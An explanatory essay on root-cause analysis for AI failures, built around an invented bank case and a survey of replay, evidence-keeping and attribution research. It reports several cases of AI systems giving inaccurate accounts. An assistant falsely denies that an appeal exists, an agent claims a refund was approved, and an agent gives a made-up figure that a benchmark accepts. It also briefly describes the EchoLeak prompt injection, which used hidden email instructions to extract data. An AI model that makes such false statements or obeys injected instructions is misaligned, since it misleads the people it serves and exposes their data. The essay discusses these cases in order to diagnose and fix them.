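# Root-cause analysis of AI errors, and turning failures into rules, tests and thresholds

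## From a wrong decision to a lasting fix

Root-cause analysis means tracing a failure back to the conditions that produced it, so that people can change them and prevent the failure from recurring. For an AI system, it starts with a wrong output or action, such as a false statement to a customer or a block on a legitimate payment. It ends with a change to the system, such as a new instruction, a different cut-off score, a test or a redesign.

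The practice is much older than machine learning. Aviation investigators follow *Annex 13* (2024) from ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency, which makes prevention the sole objective of a safety investigation and leaves blame and liability to others. Factories contributed the distinction between repairing a defective item and removing the cause of the defect, which was already in the 1994 quality vocabulary quoted in MoldMaking Technology's *Exploring ISO 9000*. Software companies contributed the postmortem, a written account of an incident, its causes and the changes it led to. Google's *Postmortem Culture* particularly emphasizes the changes that prevent a recurrence.

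A root cause is a cause whose removal would have prevented the failure and would prevent others like it. A failure may have several. Preventing similar failures is the harder requirement, and investigators often don't meet it. NASA's *Using Root-Cause Analysis to Understand Failures* (2004), an overview for a seminar on aerospace mishaps, describes how analysts usually trace a failure to the part or piece of code that broke, deal with that, and leave in place the conditions that made it break.

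### An invented example

In this invented example, a bank uses a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, to score every payment from 0 to 1 for likely fraud. The bank blocks any payment that scores at or above a threshold of 0.80. When customers object to a block, an assistant built on a language model answers them.

A hospital group changes its payment processor. The bank starts blocking patients' payments to hospitals they have paid for years, as if the money were going to an unknown merchant. When patients object, the assistant falsely tells them that there is no way to appeal.

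A failure is an output or action that is wrong by the standard the system's operator or users hold it to. The bank has two kinds. Each block on a legitimate payment is a false positive, because the system acted on a case it should have left alone. (Letting a fraudulent payment through would be a false negative.) Each denial that an appeals process exists is a false statement, whether or not the block was justified.

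An incident is a failure, or a group of related failures, that somebody records and investigates. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds that most policy definitions, including those of the OECD and the EU AI Act, are narrower because they require harm that has actually happened, while some public databases also include near misses. A morning of blocked hospital bills might not meet the EU's test for a "serious incident", which covers such things as death, serious damage to health or property, and disruption of critical infrastructure, but the bank still has good reason to investigate. The paper also leaves open whether repeat occurrences of one failure count as one incident or many. This matters to the bank because if staff log each objection as a separate complaint, nobody may notice that the complaints all involve the same hospital.

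### Stopping the harm, correcting the case, preventing recurrence

The bank now has to stop the harm, correct the case and prevent a recurrence, and finishing one of these jobs does not finish the others. To stop the harm, it can suspend automatic blocks on this hospital group's payments and send questions about appeals to staff. To correct the case, it has to release the payments it has already blocked and write to the people whom the assistant misinformed. Neither job changes the classifier or the assistant, so the next merchant to change processor may set off the same chain of events. To prevent that, the bank has to change whatever caused these failures.

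ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), the international standard for managing AI systems, separates correcting a failure from removing its causes. Under clause 10.2, an organisation must control and correct any failure to meet a requirement, which the standard calls a "nonconformity", and deal with the consequences. Separately, it must evaluate whether to eliminate the causes, "so that it does not recur or occur elsewhere", which involves determining those causes and looking for similar cases that exist or could arise. It must then take any action needed and review whether that action worked.

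The clause requires the organisation to evaluate the *need* for action on causes, and corrective actions should be in proportion to the effects, so a trivial slip may need only a correction. The word "elsewhere" extends the duty beyond the place where the failure surfaced, which for the bank means to merchants who have never complained.

The older quality standard ISO 9000 has a name for each kind of action. ANSI, the American standards institute, explains that correction eliminates a detected nonconformity. Corrective action eliminates its cause. Preventive action eliminates the cause of a *potential* nonconformity before anything has gone wrong, according to the definition that ERA's *Preventive action* reproduces for the European railways. Nearly everything an operator does after an AI failure is corrective in this sense. It is harder to determine whether it also prevents failures nobody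 has yet seen.

### The sequence of steps

The process has eight steps: detect the failure, contain it, reproduce it, explain it, choose a fix, test the fix, monitor it in use and eventually retire it. Security teams already follow a shorter cycle from the American standards agency NIST, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) summarises as preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. The longer list separates reproducing a failure from explaining it because, with learned systems, an engineer can often do one without the other. It also adds a step for retiring the fix.

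Detection depends on people more than operators might expect. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of production incidents in generative-AI cloud services, in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), a study of a single personal-assistant system with 22 incidents over about eight weeks, found that a person looking at the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures. That figure calls for caution because Wu owns and operates the system, the study is a preprint, and it excluded by design every failure that the tests had caught. Even so, the bank should worry, because it relies on patients' objections to detect errors, and the assistant is turning away the patients who object.

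Containment comes before explanation because the harm continues while engineers investigate. Engineers then reproduce the failure, usually with a replay, which means running a past case again under recorded or deliberately altered conditions. The bank could send a blocked payment through the classifier once as it arrived and once with the old processor's details in place of the new ones.

Dividing a failure's causes by the role each one played helps explain it. Wu uses three roles, which fit nearly every postmortem in the study. The trigger is the event that set the failure off, the amplifier is the flaw that let it spread, and the concealer is the gap that hid it. In the bank's case, the trigger is the hospital's change of processor. The bank cannot stop merchants from changing processors, so an explanation that stops at the trigger gives the bank nothing to repair.

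Engineers can fix an error by retraining the model, moving the threshold or altering the harness, meaning the prompts, rule files, tools, memory and checks that shape the model's work. A written rule in the harness is a plain-language instruction that the model may or may not follow, such as "tell customers how to appeal". A hard check is code that blocks an output or action without relying on the model to comply, such as a filter that stops any reply denying that an appeal exists. Matching the fix to the cause still depends largely on the judgement of whoever is on duty. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of the field, finds that current response mechanisms focus on guardrail enforcement and automated retraining. It calls for a catalogue that pairs each diagnosed cause with a suitable action, such as isolating a data source, rolling back a release or asking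 for human review.

Before releasing the fix, the bank checks it with regression tests and held-out cases. A regression test is a stored case that engineers run before each release to see whether an old failure has returned. The operator hides held-out cases from whoever designs the fix and uses them only to judge it. They help catch a fix that works on the known examples and little else.

After release, the fix has to be checked on real traffic. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* lists what to measure: whether the original problem went away, how long recovery took, whether the problem recurred, whether the response was inappropriate, and what else in the system changed as a result. Retiring fixes is the easiest step to forget. Every fix gives later engineers more to understand and maintain, and Wu eventually adopted a standing rule that removing complexity takes priority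 over adding protection.

### What differs with learned systems

Most of this would be familiar to someone who investigates failures in ordinary software. Learned systems strain the method in three places.

One is that their behaviour is probabilistic. A language model can answer the same question correctly in one conversation and wrongly in the next. Suppose the bank's assistant denies that the appeals process exists in one of every twenty conversations. Ten test conversations would all be free of the error about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power is 0.60), even if nothing had been fixed. This variability also affects programs that rely on a model's output. Wu describes one that read a model's reply by line position. Occasionally the model left out a line, which shifted every later field by one place, and users received messages with a piece of separator text as the title. Wu calls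 instruction-following "a distribution, not a contract". The classifier is more consistent, since an unchanged model will normally give identical payments the same score. But the score is an estimate based on past payments, and any workable threshold will misclassify some honest customers.

No single line of code holds the decision, either. An engineer at the bank can find the line that compares the score with 0.80, but that line is working. The score comes from numerical weights that training fitted to past transactions, and no one wrote a statement about hospitals there. Repair therefore takes other forms. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) points out that recovering a traditional system typically means patching the software, whereas an application built on a language model may also need retraining, tuning of its instructions, or filters on its prompts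 and responses. Agents, which plan and act through software tools, are even harder to repair. *AIR* (2026), which proposes an incident-response method for agents, notes that whether an agent's action is harmful often depends on intent and context, and that agents keep producing new plans that can fail in new ways. It adds that side effects accumulate from one tool to the next, which makes them harder to contain.

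An AI system's output can be wrong even when every component reports success. On the bank's bad morning, the classifier returns scores, the blocking rule applies them and the assistant replies promptly, so a dashboard of errors and response times looks normal. Wu documents a real case. A malformed character in scraped text cut a request short, and the server returned an error message. A logging function wrote that message into the channel from which the next step read its data. The language model, whose task was to find themes across the day's notes, found error messages and produced a confident analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). Every test had passed, and the user received the analysis as a routine digest.

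Silent failures also occur in systems other than Wu's assistant. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 170 confirmed silent failures in 1,030 execution traces from seven agent frameworks. In the typical failure, the work passed its unit tests but did not meet security requirements. Because the tasks came from two security-focused datasets, a bank cannot use this proportion to estimate its own failure rate.

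### Four tempting responses

Somebody at the bank will propose each of these before the day is out:

- Exempt the hospital group from blocking, which leaves every other merchant exposed on the day it changes processor.
- Raise the threshold, which leaves the classifier treating a familiar hospital as a stranger (and lets through some fraud that the bank now stops).
- Edit the assistant's prompt to mention appeals, which leaves the payments blocked and relies on a written rule that the model may not follow.
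- Add a test with one of the blocked payments, which leaves the behaviour of both systems as it was and only shows whether the failure is still there.

Each of these is defensible. The exemption is a good way to contain the harm, and the bank will want the test whatever else it does. But closing the incident afterwards would be a mistake. The exemption is a point fix, a change that stops only the observed case. A structural fix removes or blocks the mechanism behind a whole class of failures. For the bank, that might mean recognising a merchant after it changes processor, if the investigation confirms that this is the problem, and having the assistant answer questions about appeals from the bank's own records.

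A structural fix can be small. In the imaginary platform crisis, cleaning malformed characters out of scraped text would have dealt with that day's trigger. But in Wu's account, the most important change was a single redirection operator, a few characters long. It sent diagnostic messages to a separate channel, so an error from any source could no longer reach the model by that route as if it were data.

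The same study has some evidence on what happens when engineers stop at the point fix. They repaired a script that used a software module without loading it. Two days later, an automated tool introduced the same omission in eight other places, because the lesson existed only as an edit to one file. Wu describes a progression from the point fix to a general rule for engineers, and then to a scanner that checks the whole codebase automatically. Every recorded recurrence followed a point fix that had not been developed further, and no failure with a scanner in place had recurred by the study's end. But the study covers only one system over a couple of months, its own operators classified the failures, and some of the scanners had had little time to fail. The results agree with what NASA was teaching in 2004, but they fall far short of measuring the effect.

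## Reproducing the failure and keeping the evidence

The bank has to save a record of what the two systems received and did before anyone theorises about hospitals. Some of that material expires on a schedule, and staff can lose some of it while trying to fix the problem. An engineer who rewrites the assistant's prompt may well stop the false statements about appeals, but will also destroy the prompt that produced them unless somebody has kept a copy.

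### What to save

| Evidence | At the bank | Why it may be gone in a week |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The payment's fields as the classifier received them; the patient's messages | Later updates overwrite the payment record |
| Output | The block; the assistant's full reply | Conversation logs expire |
| Model version | Exact identifiers of the classifier and the language model | Retraining replaces one, and the provider may alter the other under the same name |
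| Prompt | The full text, with any rule files | An engineer edits it, perhaps to contain this incident |
| Retrieved documents | The help pages that the assistant received | Staff correct or delete a page |
| Tool calls | Each account lookup, with its arguments, response and errors | The same lookup now returns today's data |
| Settings | Temperature (how much chance enters the choice of each word); random seed (the number that starts the random-number generator) | A release changes a default |
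| Score and threshold | 0.83 against 0.80 | Someone moves the threshold, and the log holds only the word "blocked" |

Without a record of the score, a payment blocked at 0.81 looks the same as one blocked at 0.99, and nobody can work out later which blocks a different threshold would have prevented.

Settings and prompts can change quickly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the company's coding agent between 4 March and 16 April 2026: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a new way of clearing old reasoning from idle sessions, and a length limit in the system prompt. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April, so anyone who reran a March session in late April with the settings then in place was testing a different configuration.

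For agents, the fullest list of evidence comes from Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. They separate what belongs in an incident report from what the developer should retain and give investigators on request. The report should hold:

- redacted activity logs, or the parts of them that reveal nothing sensitive;
- the exact version of the model and of the system around it, with links to any public documentation;
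- runtime details such as temperature and seed;
- a description of each tool, covering its version, the actions it allows, the data it opens up and the credentials it needs.

The developer should keep the complete inputs and outputs of every component, including filters and parsing code, with timestamps and session identifiers. They should also keep change logs, tool errors and the state of each tool before, during and after use (the contents of a shopping cart, for instance). *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which covers security incidents, has a longer list that includes the agent's memory, its connections to other agents and the messages they exchanged.

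Without this evidence, investigators may be unable to identify a cause. Ezell and colleagues had only public information about EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. They could not tell whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's own or had recognised that they were not and complied anyway. The two failures may need different fixes. Ezell and colleagues did not test whether investigators with this evidence find causes more often.

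All of this has to happen before the developer deletes its records. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing. A bank with such an agreement has only its own logs. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default retention period that the developer can extend when an investigation opens, and longer storage from the outset where agents help with financial decisions or can spend a user's money.

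Recording costs little. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, describe a tool that saves a record each time an agent calls a model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. Each record holds the input, the output, the model version and the sampling settings, and the tool added about 23 microseconds per record. (They tested it on six small incidents with simulated models, so the figure says little about how well it reproduces failures from a live one.)

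Privacy is the harder constraint. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the company's internal controls kept engineers from reading the conversations they needed to reproduce several bugs, unless users had submitted them as feedback. The bank can ask for permission when a patient complains. Chawla and Koul's tool removes secrets before it stores anything, which protects customers but needs care, because changing the text can erase evidence. The trigger in Wu's imaginary platform crisis was a malformed character, which would have been lost if the logger had tidied the text.

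### Deciding which failures to investigate

A full investigation takes days of skilled work, so most operators can't fully investigate every failure. They should choose which ones to investigate based on how much harm a single case does, whether anyone can undo that harm, how often the failure happens, and whether the logs contain more cases like it.

A failure's severity and how hard it is to reverse can be reason enough to investigate it. The bank can release a blocked payment in minutes, but it cannot restore an operation that the hospital cancelled over an unpaid deposit. The false statements about appeals look milder but may be harder to undo, because a patient who believed the assistant has no reason to come back. Ezell and colleagues also treat severity as a reason to give investigators deeper access, including to the model itself.

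A failure's early frequency is a poor guide to its importance. One of Anthropic's 2025 bugs sent requests to the wrong type of server, at first affecting about 0.8% of requests to one model. Over three weeks later, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. The share of requests also understated how many people were affected, since about 30% of the Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message misrouted. After any change in traffic, the bank therefore needs to recheck failures it had set aside as rare.

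To find similar cases, the bank should search its logs for the suspected conditions, whether or not anybody complained. Complaints undercount silent failures, which in Wu's system mostly came to light because a person happened to read the output. The bank could pull every blocked payment where the customer had paid the merchant before but the processor had changed since the last payment. Suppose the search returns 340 blocks across twelve merchants, and only nine of those customers complained. The bank now has a class of failures to investigate and cases for testing a fix.

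If the search finds nothing and the harm was slight and reversible, the bank can correct the case, keep the evidence and stop investigating. The saved record lets someone recognise the failure if it happens again.

### Rerunning and replaying

Reproducing the classifier's mistake should be easy. An engineer loads the archived version, feeds it the saved fields and should get 0.83 again. If the number differs, the record is incomplete or the version is wrong.

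The assistant's failures are harder to reproduce, even at temperature zero, where the model should always choose the most probable next word. Providers process many customers' requests in batches. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the size of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore the rounding, so one customer's answer can depend on who else was using the service. Fixing the seed doesn't help, because a seed controls only the random choice among words. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the resulting variation is negligible for words with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A single changed word can change the rest of the conversation.

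Engineers can remove this variation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the company Thinking Machines Lab obtained 1,000 identical outputs from a small open model by making the arithmetic independent of batch size, which reduced throughput by roughly 61.5%. According to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a model that runs locally, one request at a time and with a fixed seed, also replays exactly. A bank that rents its model from a provider usually can't use either method.

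Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured how often agent failures can be reproduced. They ran 200 web tasks through three multi-agent systems, recorded 536 failures, and tried to reproduce each one three times at temperature zero. Restarting the task from the beginning produced the same failure in 68% of attempts, and in all three attempts for only 41% of cases. Replaying the recorded model and tool responses up to the point of failure, then letting the system continue live, raised those figures to 81% and 52%. The gain was about 10 percentage points when replay could reuse only two or three recorded steps, and about 26 points when it could reuse nine or more. All the runs used one model, and another language model judged whether two failures were the same, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other systems.

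### How many runs are enough

Suppose each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. A single run is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* runs are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, that number must be no higher than 0.05, which gives

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

At a failure rate of 2%, this is −2.996 divided by −0.0202, or 148.3, so the bank needs 149 runs.

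| Failure rate | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The bank seldom knows *p* in advance. It can estimate the rate from its logs, or plan for the lowest rate that would still be a problem.

The same equation shows what a clean series is worth. If *n* runs produce no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. After 300 clean runs the bound is 1%. Had the true rate been higher than that, at least 95% of such series would have contained a failure. If the assistant discusses 20,000 blocked payments a month, a 1% bound still leaves room for 200 false denials. The shortcut is slightly pessimistic for short series: ten clean runs give 30%, where the exact figure is 26%. (How many failures a stored test may show and still pass is a separate decision.)

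All of this assumes that the runs are independent and share one failure rate, which is often untrue in practice. If the bank sends one payment through an unchanged classifier 149 times, it gets the same result each time and has only one observation. Tests of the assistant have the same problem when a cache returns a stored answer.

Routing can also keep repeated runs from being independent, and this is harder to notice. In Anthropic's 2025 incident, a user whose request reached a wrongly configured server was likely to reach the same server with each follow-up. If 2% of sessions land on a bad server and stay there, an engineer who makes all 149 runs in one session has a 2% chance of seeing the failure, not the 95% the formula gives. Each run should start in a fresh session, and the runs should be spread across different times of day.

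Failure rates also differ from case to case. If each failure that Luan and colleagues recorded had an independent 68% chance of recurring in each rerun, about 31% of the failures would have recurred in all three. The observed figure was 41%, which suggests that some failures recur almost every time and others rarely, so an average rate may not describe any of them. The bank should estimate the rate separately for the conversations it cares about.

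### When the failure will not return

When a failure doesn't recur on replay, either it happened by chance, the model or the data have changed, or the replay lacks some of the original context. The bank can tell which by first replaying the case with everything at its recorded value, enough times to catch an intermittent failure, and then swapping in one live component at a time.

Chance is the easiest explanation to check, so it comes first. If the failure rate estimated from the logs is 5%, ten clean runs are unsurprising. After 59 clean runs, chance is a poor explanation, and patient reports can help narrow down the cause. If patients still report the failure while the test environment stays clean, the replay is probably missing something. If the reports have also stopped and containment doesn't explain why, the model or the data may have changed.

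The bank can load the old version of its own classifier, but for a rented model it needs a baseline from before the incident. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe a cheap way to get one in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They sent the single letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for over four months and compared the probabilities returned for the next word. They flagged 37 suspected changes at 29 of the services and none at the 19 run by OpenAI. No provider they contacted confirmed a change, and the method cannot show what changed. It also works only where a provider reveals the probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by using prompts on which two next words are almost tied, so that a small change to the model changes which word it returns.

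The 37 suspected changes amount to 0.86 per service per year, or less than a 2% chance per service in any given week. The researchers used a strict threshold for flagging changes, so the true rate may be higher. Even so, an engineer who can't reproduce last week's failure should have some evidence before blaming a silent model update.

If the failure returns with the recorded documents and tool responses but not with live ones, the data have changed since the original run. In one of Luan and colleagues' cases, Wikipedia answered the original request normally but rejected the replayed one because it had received too many requests. At the bank, someone may have added the new processor to the merchant directory after the failure.

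Missing context takes the longest to find because nobody thought to record it. One of the Claude Code bugs in 2026 appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, so tests in fresh sessions could not reveal it. After the idle period, the software discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce, one by suppressing it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took over a week to confirm the cause. During the 2025 incident, one bug appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were switched on.

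Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, looked for such gaps systematically. They took 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, and reran the agents' recorded code without calling any model. With the documented settings, 42 runs matched the originals. When the researchers also reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 matched. Most of the mismatches were harmless differences in the text about expiring login credentials. Comparing only database changes and the final verdict reduced the difference between the two methods from 26 runs to four. An engineer should therefore read a mismatch before concluding that the replay failed.

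Matching results can also be misleading. In one case, two reconstructions matched on every output, database change and verdict that Liu and Lu checked. But after the same log-out command, an old credential still worked in one and failed in the other, because the list of cancelled credentials was kept in memory, not in the database. The study covers one old version of one benchmark, but most deployed systems have clocks, caches and login sessions.

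A successful rerun is weak evidence of a repair. Luan and colleagues reran failed tasks up to three times without fixing anything, and 6.9% succeeded. They also reran 54 successful tasks three times each, and 39 failed at least once. In one "repaired" case, the system had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve. It never obtained the weather records, but answered "30%" based on general historical patterns, and the benchmark accepted the answer.

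Sometimes the operator has to act without reproducing the failure. Anthropic confirmed that one 2025 bug affected its Haiku 3.5 model but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 after extensive investigation. It rolled back the suspect change on both models, which is sensible when a change is easy to reverse and the harm is plausible. In such a case, the bank should record the cause as unconfirmed, note how many times it tried to reproduce the failure and under what conditions, and add the logging that would have confirmed or ruled out the cause.

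## Finding the causes

The bank can now reproduce both of its failures, the wrongful blocks and the assistant's false statements about appeals. A cause of either failure is something without which the failure would not have happened, or would have happened less often. Interviews, diagrams and lists of questions help investigators think of possible causes. To test one, they have to rerun the case without it, or compare cases that had it with cases that did not.

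### "Why" questions and fault trees

The simplest method, which Toyota made famous, is to ask why the failure happened, ask why again of the answer, and carry on for about five rounds. At the bank, this might go as follows:

1. Why did the bank block the payment? It scored 0.83, and the threshold is 0.80.
2. Why did it score 0.83? The classifier treated the hospital as a merchant the patient had never paid.
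3. Why? The bank's software identifies a merchant partly by its processor's code, so a new processor made a new merchant.
4. Why does the software work that way? Its engineers assumed that merchants keep their processors.
5. Why did nobody correct them? The team that registers processor changes doesn't tell the fraud team.

This takes ten minutes and traces the error well beyond the line of code that compares the score with 0.80. The method is popular enough that AWS's *Using 5 Whys analysis in incident reports* describes a version for automatically generated reports. Its weakness is that it follows a single chain of causes, so two people can answer every question truthfully and arrive at different root causes. At the third question, an investigator could have asked why the classifier treats unknown merchants as so suspicious, which would have led to the training data. Neither that chain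 nor the original one reaches the assistant.

Chance also plays a part in some errors. *The Postmortem With No Root Cause*, a blog post (Pan, 2026), describes an agent that told a customer a refund was approved when it wasn't. Replays gave the right answer nine times in ten, and Pan concludes that there is no root cause in the sense that postmortem templates intend. This is only partly right, because although chance may decide which conversation goes wrong, something makes the failure rate one in ten rather than one in a thousand, and engineers can look for that.

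A fault tree shows several chains of causes at once. The investigator writes the failure at the top and works downwards, joining events with AND where all are needed and with OR where any one is enough. At the bank, a wrongful block stays in place if the patient never objects, OR if the patient objects AND the assistant denies that an appeal exists.

Adding probabilities to the tree can show which branch matters. Of the 340 customers in the bank's search, nine complained. Suppose the assistant turns away 8% of customers who complain, and staff release the payments of the other 92%. Then 97.6% of the wrongful blocks remain in place. Fixing the assistant completely would lower that to only 97.4%, while getting half of the customers who didn't complain to do so would lower it to about 53%.

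A fault tree contains only the events that somebody thought of. It also works best with parts that either work or fail. "The classifier scored the payment too high" is a single box at the bottom of the tree, because the model's weights don't divide into working and broken ones.

### When nothing broke

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) for accidents that broken parts cannot explain. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that accidents in AI systems can likewise come from the way components interact, even when each works as designed.

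Wu describes an odd failure in which an agent saved a note that it had finished a task, in a file whose name the surrounding software reserved for its own use. Any text in that file switched on a mode in which the model could answer with a short code, and another component removed the code before delivery. For 13 hours, the user received no reply to any message, even though every component was working as its designers intended.

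Leveson's *CAST Handbook* (2019) divides an accident analysis into five parts. Investigators first establish what was lost, without assigning blame, and which constraints should have prevented it. They then diagram the control structure, showing who or what directs each part of the system and what feedback they receive. For each controller, they ask what it did, what information it had, and why its action seemed reasonable. Next, they look for flaws that run across the whole structure, such as poor communication or conflicting incentives. Finally, they recommend changes.

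At the bank, the merchant team approves processor changes and doesn't have to report them. The fraud team sees one overall block rate each week. The customer-service team sees few appeals and concludes that the assistant is doing well. Each team is acting sensibly, but none has the information it needs.

CAST is good at finding such gaps, but it does not measure how much each one contributed. Its interviews take time, so it suits serious incidents.

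### Changing one thing and running it again

For that, engineers return to replay and swap one component at a time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls this differential testing, and recommends ruling out the test equipment and the environment before blaming the agent. The bank's engineers might get these results for one payment:

| Replay | Score |
|---|---|
| Everything as recorded | 0.83 |
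| Old processor's code restored | 0.34 |
| New code, but with the patient's history of paying the hospital restored | 0.38 |
| New code, no history, half the amount | 0.81 |

Restoring the old code brings the score far below the threshold, so the change of processor mattered. Restoring the payment history brings the score almost as low, so the high score comes mostly from the missing history and only a little from the new processor itself. The amount has little effect on the score.

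One run per row is enough because the classifier is consistent. The third row needs care, though, because it describes a payment that the bank's software cannot currently produce, and classifiers can behave strangely on inputs unlike their training data. The engineers should repeat the test on many of the 340 payments before relying on the result.

The assistant needs far more runs. If it fails in 8% of conversations, two hundred runs would produce about 16 failures, enough to notice if a change brings the number down to one.

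Diagnostic tools can also mislead investigators. Wu describes a backup that failed for 60 days while the operators tested and rejected six explanations. The operating system was denying both the backup program and the diagnostic tools access to the disk. The tools returned empty results, which the operators recorded as normal. A log search at the bank could fail the same way if it lacks permission to read some of the payments and simply returns zero cases.

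Sometimes the evidence still fits more than one possible cause. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends recording the cause as unresolved and noting which observation is missing, which is more useful than a confident guess.

### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

Wu's division into three roles helps organise the causes that testing has not ruled out. For the payments, the trigger is still the hospital group's change of processor. The amplifier is the weight the classifier gives to unknown merchants, which led it to score a new code at 0.83. The concealer is a dashboard that averages the block rate over all merchants.

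Suppose the 340 wrongful blocks all fell in one week. The bank handles 2,000,000 payments a week and normally blocks 6,000 of them, or 0.30%. The extra blocks raise that to 0.317%, a change nobody would notice. But the twelve affected merchants accounted for 1,700 of the week's payments, so the bank wrongly blocked 20% of their payments. A dashboard with a row for each merchant would have shown the problem on the first day.

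Wu's procedure also requires investigators to explain why the failure didn't happen earlier, by finding conditions that were harmless separately and had just combined. For example, the classifier may have rated unknown merchants as risky for years, but this didn't harm the hospital's patients until the bank's software started to treat the hospital as an unknown merchant.

Wu argues that the possible triggers are endless, while amplifiers and concealers are part of the system and limited in number. The most effective single repairs in Wu's records dealt with an amplifier or a concealer.

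But assigning these roles takes judgement. One could equally call the software's way of identifying merchants the amplifier. An amplifier also isn't necessarily a mistake, since payments to unknown merchants may well be riskier, and a classifier that ignored this would miss fraud.

### Two causes that each explain 94%

The assistant's failure shows why there may be no single root cause. Suppose the engineers suspect an outdated help page, which says that blocks are final, and an instruction in the prompt to give customers a definite answer. They replay the conversations in all four combinations and measure how often the assistant falsely denies that an appeal exists:

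| | Instruction present | Instruction removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Outdated page present** | 8% | 0.5% |
| **Outdated page removed** | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Removing the page eliminates 7.5 of the 8 percentage points, and so does removing the instruction. Each therefore seems to explain 94% of the failure, and the two shares add up to 188%.

The arithmetic is correct because nearly all the harm requires both conditions, so removing either one removes nearly all of it. Phenylketonuria, a well-known example from medicine, requires both an inherited enzyme defect and an ordinary diet, so one could call it entirely genetic or entirely dietary. The table doesn't show which condition is the root cause, and dividing the harm equally between them would only be a convention. An engineer who happened to test the page first could report that it explained 94% of the failure, close the incident and never look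 at the instruction.

Testing one change at a time can also miss real causes. Suppose two help pages both say that blocks are final, and either is enough to mislead the assistant. Removing only one leaves the failure rate near 8%, so the engineer tests each page in turn and wrongly rules out both. Removing both pages together would reveal the problem.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Seven components, each present or absent, make 128 combinations, so running each one 200 times takes 25,600 conversations. Engineers therefore have to choose which combinations to test, and the diagrams and interviews are most useful for making that choice.

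Some agent failures have no single step that ruined the run. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined 596 failures by agents handling simulated airline and retail customers. They used replay to look for the first action that made the task impossible. They found such an action in only 66 failures (11%), and the share ranged from about 2% in retail to nearly 40% for the airline. In the rest, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded. Something such as the model or the prompt presumably caused this, but an investigator won't find it by looking for a fatal step.

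### The case against root causes

Richard Cook, an anaesthetist who studied accidents, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that it is a mistake to single out one root cause. He said that complex systems always contain faults, and that a serious accident happens when several combine, none of which would have been enough alone. He attributed the search for a root cause to a social need to put blame somewhere. He also cautioned that hindsight makes warning signs look much clearer to investigators than they did to the people involved.

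Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017), in *The problem with root cause analysis*, criticise how hospitals use the method. The name suggests that there is one cause. Investigators often lack the time and training to do the work well, and the interests of the organisation can shape what they report. They tend to recommend weak fixes, such as reminders and more training. Hospitals also investigate incidents one by one, so what one hospital learns may never reach another with the same problem.

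The usual reply is that none of this requires a single cause or anyone to blame. An investigation can list several causes. Aviation investigators already leave blame to others, and Leveson's method assumes that people had reasons for what they did. Cook's premise even supports the reply, because if an accident needs several conditions at once, removing any one of them would have prevented it, as the assistant's four combinations show.

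This addresses the objections to single causes and to blame, but not Peerally and colleagues' complaints about practice, since a bank can carefully identify five causes and still do nothing more than send everyone a reminder. Hindsight also remains a problem, but investigators can at least check how often the supposed warning sign appeared when nothing went wrong. If sixty merchants changed processor last year and only twelve had payments wrongly blocked, the change alone doesn't explain the blocked payments.

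### Automatic attribution

Finding causes by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. Much of their work concerns multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents share a task.

One approach is to classify failures by type. Cemri and colleagues (2025) developed MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which has 14 failure modes in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and verification of the result. MAST covers 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor*. Wu reports strong agreement between the human annotators, with a kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). *Maat* (2026) notes that the percentages for the modes changed between revisions, so how common each one is remains less settled.

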